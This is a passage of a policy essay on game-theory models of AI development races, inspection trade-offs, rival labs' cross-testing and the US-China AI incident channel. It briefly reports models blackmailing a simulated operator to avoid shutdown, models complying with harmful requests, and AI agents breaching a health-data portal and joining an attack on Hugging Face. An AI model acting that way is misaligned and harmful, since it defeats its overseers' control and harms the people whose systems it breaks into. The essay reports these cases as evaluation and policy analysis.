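If the average lag is longer than five years, stopping first is worth less than 2, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. With a shorter lag, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each may delay in the hope that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast enough, the expected delay is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

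The five-year limit on lags shrinks as events speed up, which makes it harder to meet. If profits, risks and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the limit would be six months.

### Three zones of trust

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Let *p* be the firm's probability that the rival is willing to stop when stopping makes sense. Suppose the average lag is four years and the firms have talked about stopping on a particular date.

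If the rival does stop on that date, a firm that waits for proof gets 4.09 instead of 5, so waiting loses it 0.91. If the rival never stops, a firm that stops gets 1.25 instead of 2, so stopping loses it 0.75. The firm should stop on the agreed date if

0.91*p* ≥ 0.75(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be at least 45%.

Stopping first, without knowing that the rival plans to stop, requires much more trust. It raises the firm's payoff from 2 to only 2.14 if the rival responds, and still lowers it to 1.25 if the rival never does. The firm should take this risk only if *p* is above 84%.

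Below 45% trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both would have been willing to stop. Between 45% and 84%, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 84%, racing forever becomes unlikely. At 95% trust, for example, the chance that two willing firms never stop is less than 8%.

Faster detection changes the thresholds in opposite directions.

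| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 45% | 84% |
| 2.5 years | 51% | 60% |
| 1 year | 66% | 36% |

Suppose each firm trusts the other at 50%. With a four-year lag in detecting whether the other has stopped, they can agree to stop on the same day. If better monitoring cuts the lag to two and a half years, the agreement fails, because each firm does better by waiting to see whether the other has stopped. If monitoring cuts the lag further, to one year, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because the rival will notice and follow fairly soon.

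A modest improvement in transparency can therefore cause an agreement to fail, although a large improvement would have made the agreement unnecessary. This happens only when trust is moderate. Firms that trust each other at 90% can stop together at any of these lags.

The model's least realistic assumption is that firms cannot restart development after stopping. An AI developer can resume training whenever it likes, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the two-year limit would not hold if firms could do so. The threat of resuming might lead both firms to stop earlier, but it could also sustain a longer race. They also consider a danger that remains after development stops, for example because a risky system is still in use. Firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer.

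### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that stopping is permanent. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any time. Safety research and public institutions advance at a constant speed *g*, below 1. Development is safe as long as the more capable firm is no further ahead than safety work allows. Beyond that point, both firms face the hazard λ. In the full model λ can rise as the gap widens, but the calculations below keep it constant.

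Both firms can race at speed 1, or pace by developing at speed *g*. Compared with racing, pacing together gives up a share 1 − *g* of the growth in profits, which is α − β when both develop, and removes the hazard. It is better for both firms if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With α at 0.3, β at 0.2 and *g* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.05. If racing carries a yearly hazard of at least 0.05, both firms do at least as well by pacing.

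But each firm controls only its own choice. Suppose λ is 0.1, twice the threshold, and the discount rate is again 20%. The table shows what a firm gets, in years of current profit, if the two start level and neither ever changes strategy.

| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always paces | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Firm always races | 10 | 5 |

If the firms had to choose once and for all, each would race, whatever it expected the other to do. Both can keep pacing because each can respond to the other. A firm that starts racing gets 10 only if its rival goes on pacing. If the rival sees the change and immediately starts racing too, the firm gets 5, which is less than the 6.7 it got while both were pacing.

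Racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless gets 5 by racing and 2.9 by pacing. Both firms know they would be better off pacing together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

Slowing down alone is worthwhile only at a higher hazard than slowing down together. When both firms slow down, each recovers some of its lost profit because its rival is also advancing less. A firm that slows down alone recovers nothing, so it gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 0.15. With a hazard between 0.05 and 0.15, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Below 0.05, firms can't sustain pacing, and above 0.15, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

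Faster safety work lowers both thresholds. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.02 and 0.06. At a hazard of 0.1, the firms would then no longer be stuck in a race that both dislike, because the leading firm would do better to slow down even if its rival kept racing.

The firms also have to start pacing early enough. If they are already far ahead of safety work, they must pause until it catches up, earning less and facing the hazard while they wait. In the example, pausing is worthwhile only if safety work can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needs longer, both firms prefer to keep racing, even though they would have preferred pacing at the outset.

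### How hidden models weaken pacing

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag of L years, during which a new capability stays hidden and earns no profit. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of L(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, and the rival can't close that gap by racing later.

With λ at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, secretly switching to racing is worth

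10 − 5e^(−0.1L)

This is 5, the value of an open race, when L is zero, and it rises towards 10 as the lag grows. It equals 6.7, the value of pacing, when L is about 4.05 years. The firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than that.

The limit is much shorter when the danger is only slightly above the threshold.

| Yearly hazard | Longest deployment lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
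| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 8 months |
| 0.08 | 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 4.1 years |

Pacing can last at a hazard of 0.15 or more, however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR.

Nobody has measured α, β, *g* or λ for AI, and the model assumes that both firms agree on them. People in the industry disagree about the danger by far more than the gap between 0.05 and 0.15. If one developer puts the hazard at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.02, the second has no reason to pace, even if it can clearly see the first doing so. Sharing evidence about the danger may therefore matter as much as sharing evidence about progress. The model also includes only profits, and firms that cared about harm to others would pace more readily.

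*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that must each either race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium. It assumes that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and compares how bad that disaster would be with how good it would be to win safely. Suppose the states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and the more capable side usually wins. Racing is then the only stable outcome if the disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. In between, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. When one state is well ahead, there can also be a stable outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The states choose only once, so neither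 can respond if the other breaks the moratorium, and the model doesn't explain how they would come to trust each other enough to pause. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

### What inspection gives away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why states often refuse transparency, which these models treat as something rivals can simply increase. An agreement needs enough inspection to show that nobody is cheating, but the same inspection can show an enemy where and how to attack. If detecting cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

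Suppose a state would gain 40 by cheating undetected and lose 60 if inspectors caught it. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 40%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the state, and that every 10 percentage points of detection reveal secrets worth 3 to it. It will accept at most a 33% chance of detection, so no agreement is possible. If a better inspection method revealed half as much, the state could accept up to 67%, and any chance of detection between 40% and 67% would work.

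Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. To prove that it had given up its banned weapons, Iraq had to let inspectors into sites belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of them. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where it had no weapons to hide.

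Negotiators have sometimes agreed on inspections that check one thing and reveal little else. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could measure and X-ray large containers leaving the factory to check for banned missiles, but they could not go inside.

For AI, the trade-off is hardest with model weights. An inspector who held the weights could test a model thoroughly, but could also copy them onto a few hard drives and give the rival the model. A developer can reduce this danger by letting inspectors run tests on computers it controls. The inspectors then need proof that they are testing the real model and that the developer has no stronger one elsewhere. A cryptographic hash of the weights can later show that a particular model is the one they tested, but it can't show that no other model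 exists.

Data centres are easier to inspect without helping a rival copy a model, since counting chips doesn't expose one. But to verify that a developer is pacing its development, inspectors would have to see what the chips are doing, which could also reveal how the developer trains its models. Seeing the power and cooling systems would help anyone planning sabotage. A state that fears the kind of attack Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe therefore has good reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres, which are the buildings its rival most wants to see.

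Test results reveal the least, but a score is weak evidence of restraint because a developer can choose which model to submit. More detailed results are more convincing but more dangerous to share. For example, a report that a model can break into a certain kind of network warns others of the threat, but the full record of how it did so would also show them how to repeat the attack.

An agreement on AI might begin with a trusted third party running tests on the developer's own computers and giving the rival only a few agreed results. An agreement to limit the speed of development would require sharing much more information, because it depends on what developers are doing with models that no outsider has seen.

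### What rivals have shared

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies accessed the models through the same services customers use, with some external safeguards relaxed so that filters would not block the tests.

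Anthropic mostly used simulated situations to look for dangerous behaviour, such as helping with misuse, flattering users or acting to avoid being shut down. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more readily with harmful requests from simulated users, including requests for help planning attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to keep themselves running.

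OpenAI tested how well Claude followed instructions, resisted jailbreaks and avoided false statements. Claude followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. In a test of factual questions, it refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Each company published some findings that favoured its competitor, which makes the results more credible than a company's report on itself. But the results don't rank the models fairly, because each company had designed its tests around its own models and knew better how to run those models. The exercise also covered only released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 on 7 August, almost three weeks before the results came out. The results therefore revealed little about how far ahead or behind either company was.

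The tests didn't require either company to hand over weights, but access to a rival's model was still sensitive. *Wired* reported in early August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had broken terms that forbid using it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for safety testing.

Governments have also tested models together. In November 2024 several of them launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Before its first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, several languages and the tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. The American and British institutes also published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and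 OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2025 members of the network tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber abilities.

This work gives governments common methods, which rivals would need before they could agree that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. But the institutes belong mostly to allies, and China was not among the network's founders. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but this was an assessment of a rival's model rather than an exchange of information with the rival.

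### The calls to pace development

The idea of pacing spread quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him.

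The news agency ANI reported in September that Amodei had proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators address the deployment lag because they can see models before release. How much they help depends on what they may tell the company's rivals. If they report only to the company that admits them, its rivals learn nothing and have no more reason to pace. If they also tell rivals how capable the company's internal models are, the lag shrinks, but the company has to trust the evaluators with some of its most valuable secrets.

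Executives who say they would slow down if others did are describing the middle range of the model, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. Their statements may help shift expectations towards pacing. But a developer that intended to keep racing could say the same thing, since it would also want its competitors to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

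Chinese leaders have reasons to see the calls for a slowdown as containment. If everyone slowed to the same speed, the American lead would remain, and the United States would still restrict China's supply of advanced chips. Amodei supports those restrictions, and his company has called for a decisive lead for America and its allies, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Amodei's proposal to pace development was also meant to secure that lead.

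In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader slows down while the follower keeps developing at full speed, and they pace together only once the follower has caught up. Few people in Washington would accept those terms. President Trump has said that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Beijing might accept them, but Americans would then have to give up what many of them want from pacing. The kind of pacing Washington might accept looks much like containment to Beijing.

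### The US-China channel

The two governments have agreed to a narrower arrangement, with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments announced it after Xi Jinping and Trump met during Xi's visit to Washington. On 24 September 2026, while Xi was there, China's Commerce Ministry said that American and Chinese negotiators had held a first dialogue on AI during their latest trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

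The American and Chinese announcements differed slightly. The American text called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text called it AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, but China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), said the next exchange would take place in November. The passages on AI set no limit on how fast either country may develop it.

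The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's Greek-language report of 28 September pointed out. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested incidents it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Chan, who doubts that the two countries are in a single race, expected it to cover accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

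Such incidents have already occurred. VOA mentions the attack on Hugging Face and an OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached a government portal for health data. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might reasonably mistake it for an attack by the American government. A prompt message from Washington could prevent retaliation.

Washington could send the message promptly only if it knew what had happened, and OpenAI did not recognise its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. Triolo noted that each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He also thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off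 applies here too, because to show that a break-in was an accident, a government might have to describe what its developer's unreleased agents can do.

A warning also has to be believable. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that a break-in was deliberate. If the United States would call it an accident either way, the estimate should stay at 20%. If the United States also supplied logs that it could produce after 90% of real accidents but convincingly fake after only 10% of deliberate attacks, the estimate would fall to under 3%. The channel will therefore be most useful if the two sides agree beforehand on what evidence to send.

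Even a reliable channel would do little to support pacing. Each side would use it to learn about accidents after they happened, but pacing requires each to know how fast the other is developing unreleased models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

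On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of the technology, but warned against illusions about their differences. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

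Sharing testing methods is a sensible place to start, because a government can explain how it tests for dangerous cyber abilities without revealing how its own developers' models performed. If American and Chinese evaluators used similar tests, their estimates of the danger might converge, and pacing is possible only if both sides think the danger is high enough. But neither government could tell from a shared method whether the other had slowed down. To check that, each would have to let the other, or a third party both trust, test its secret models.
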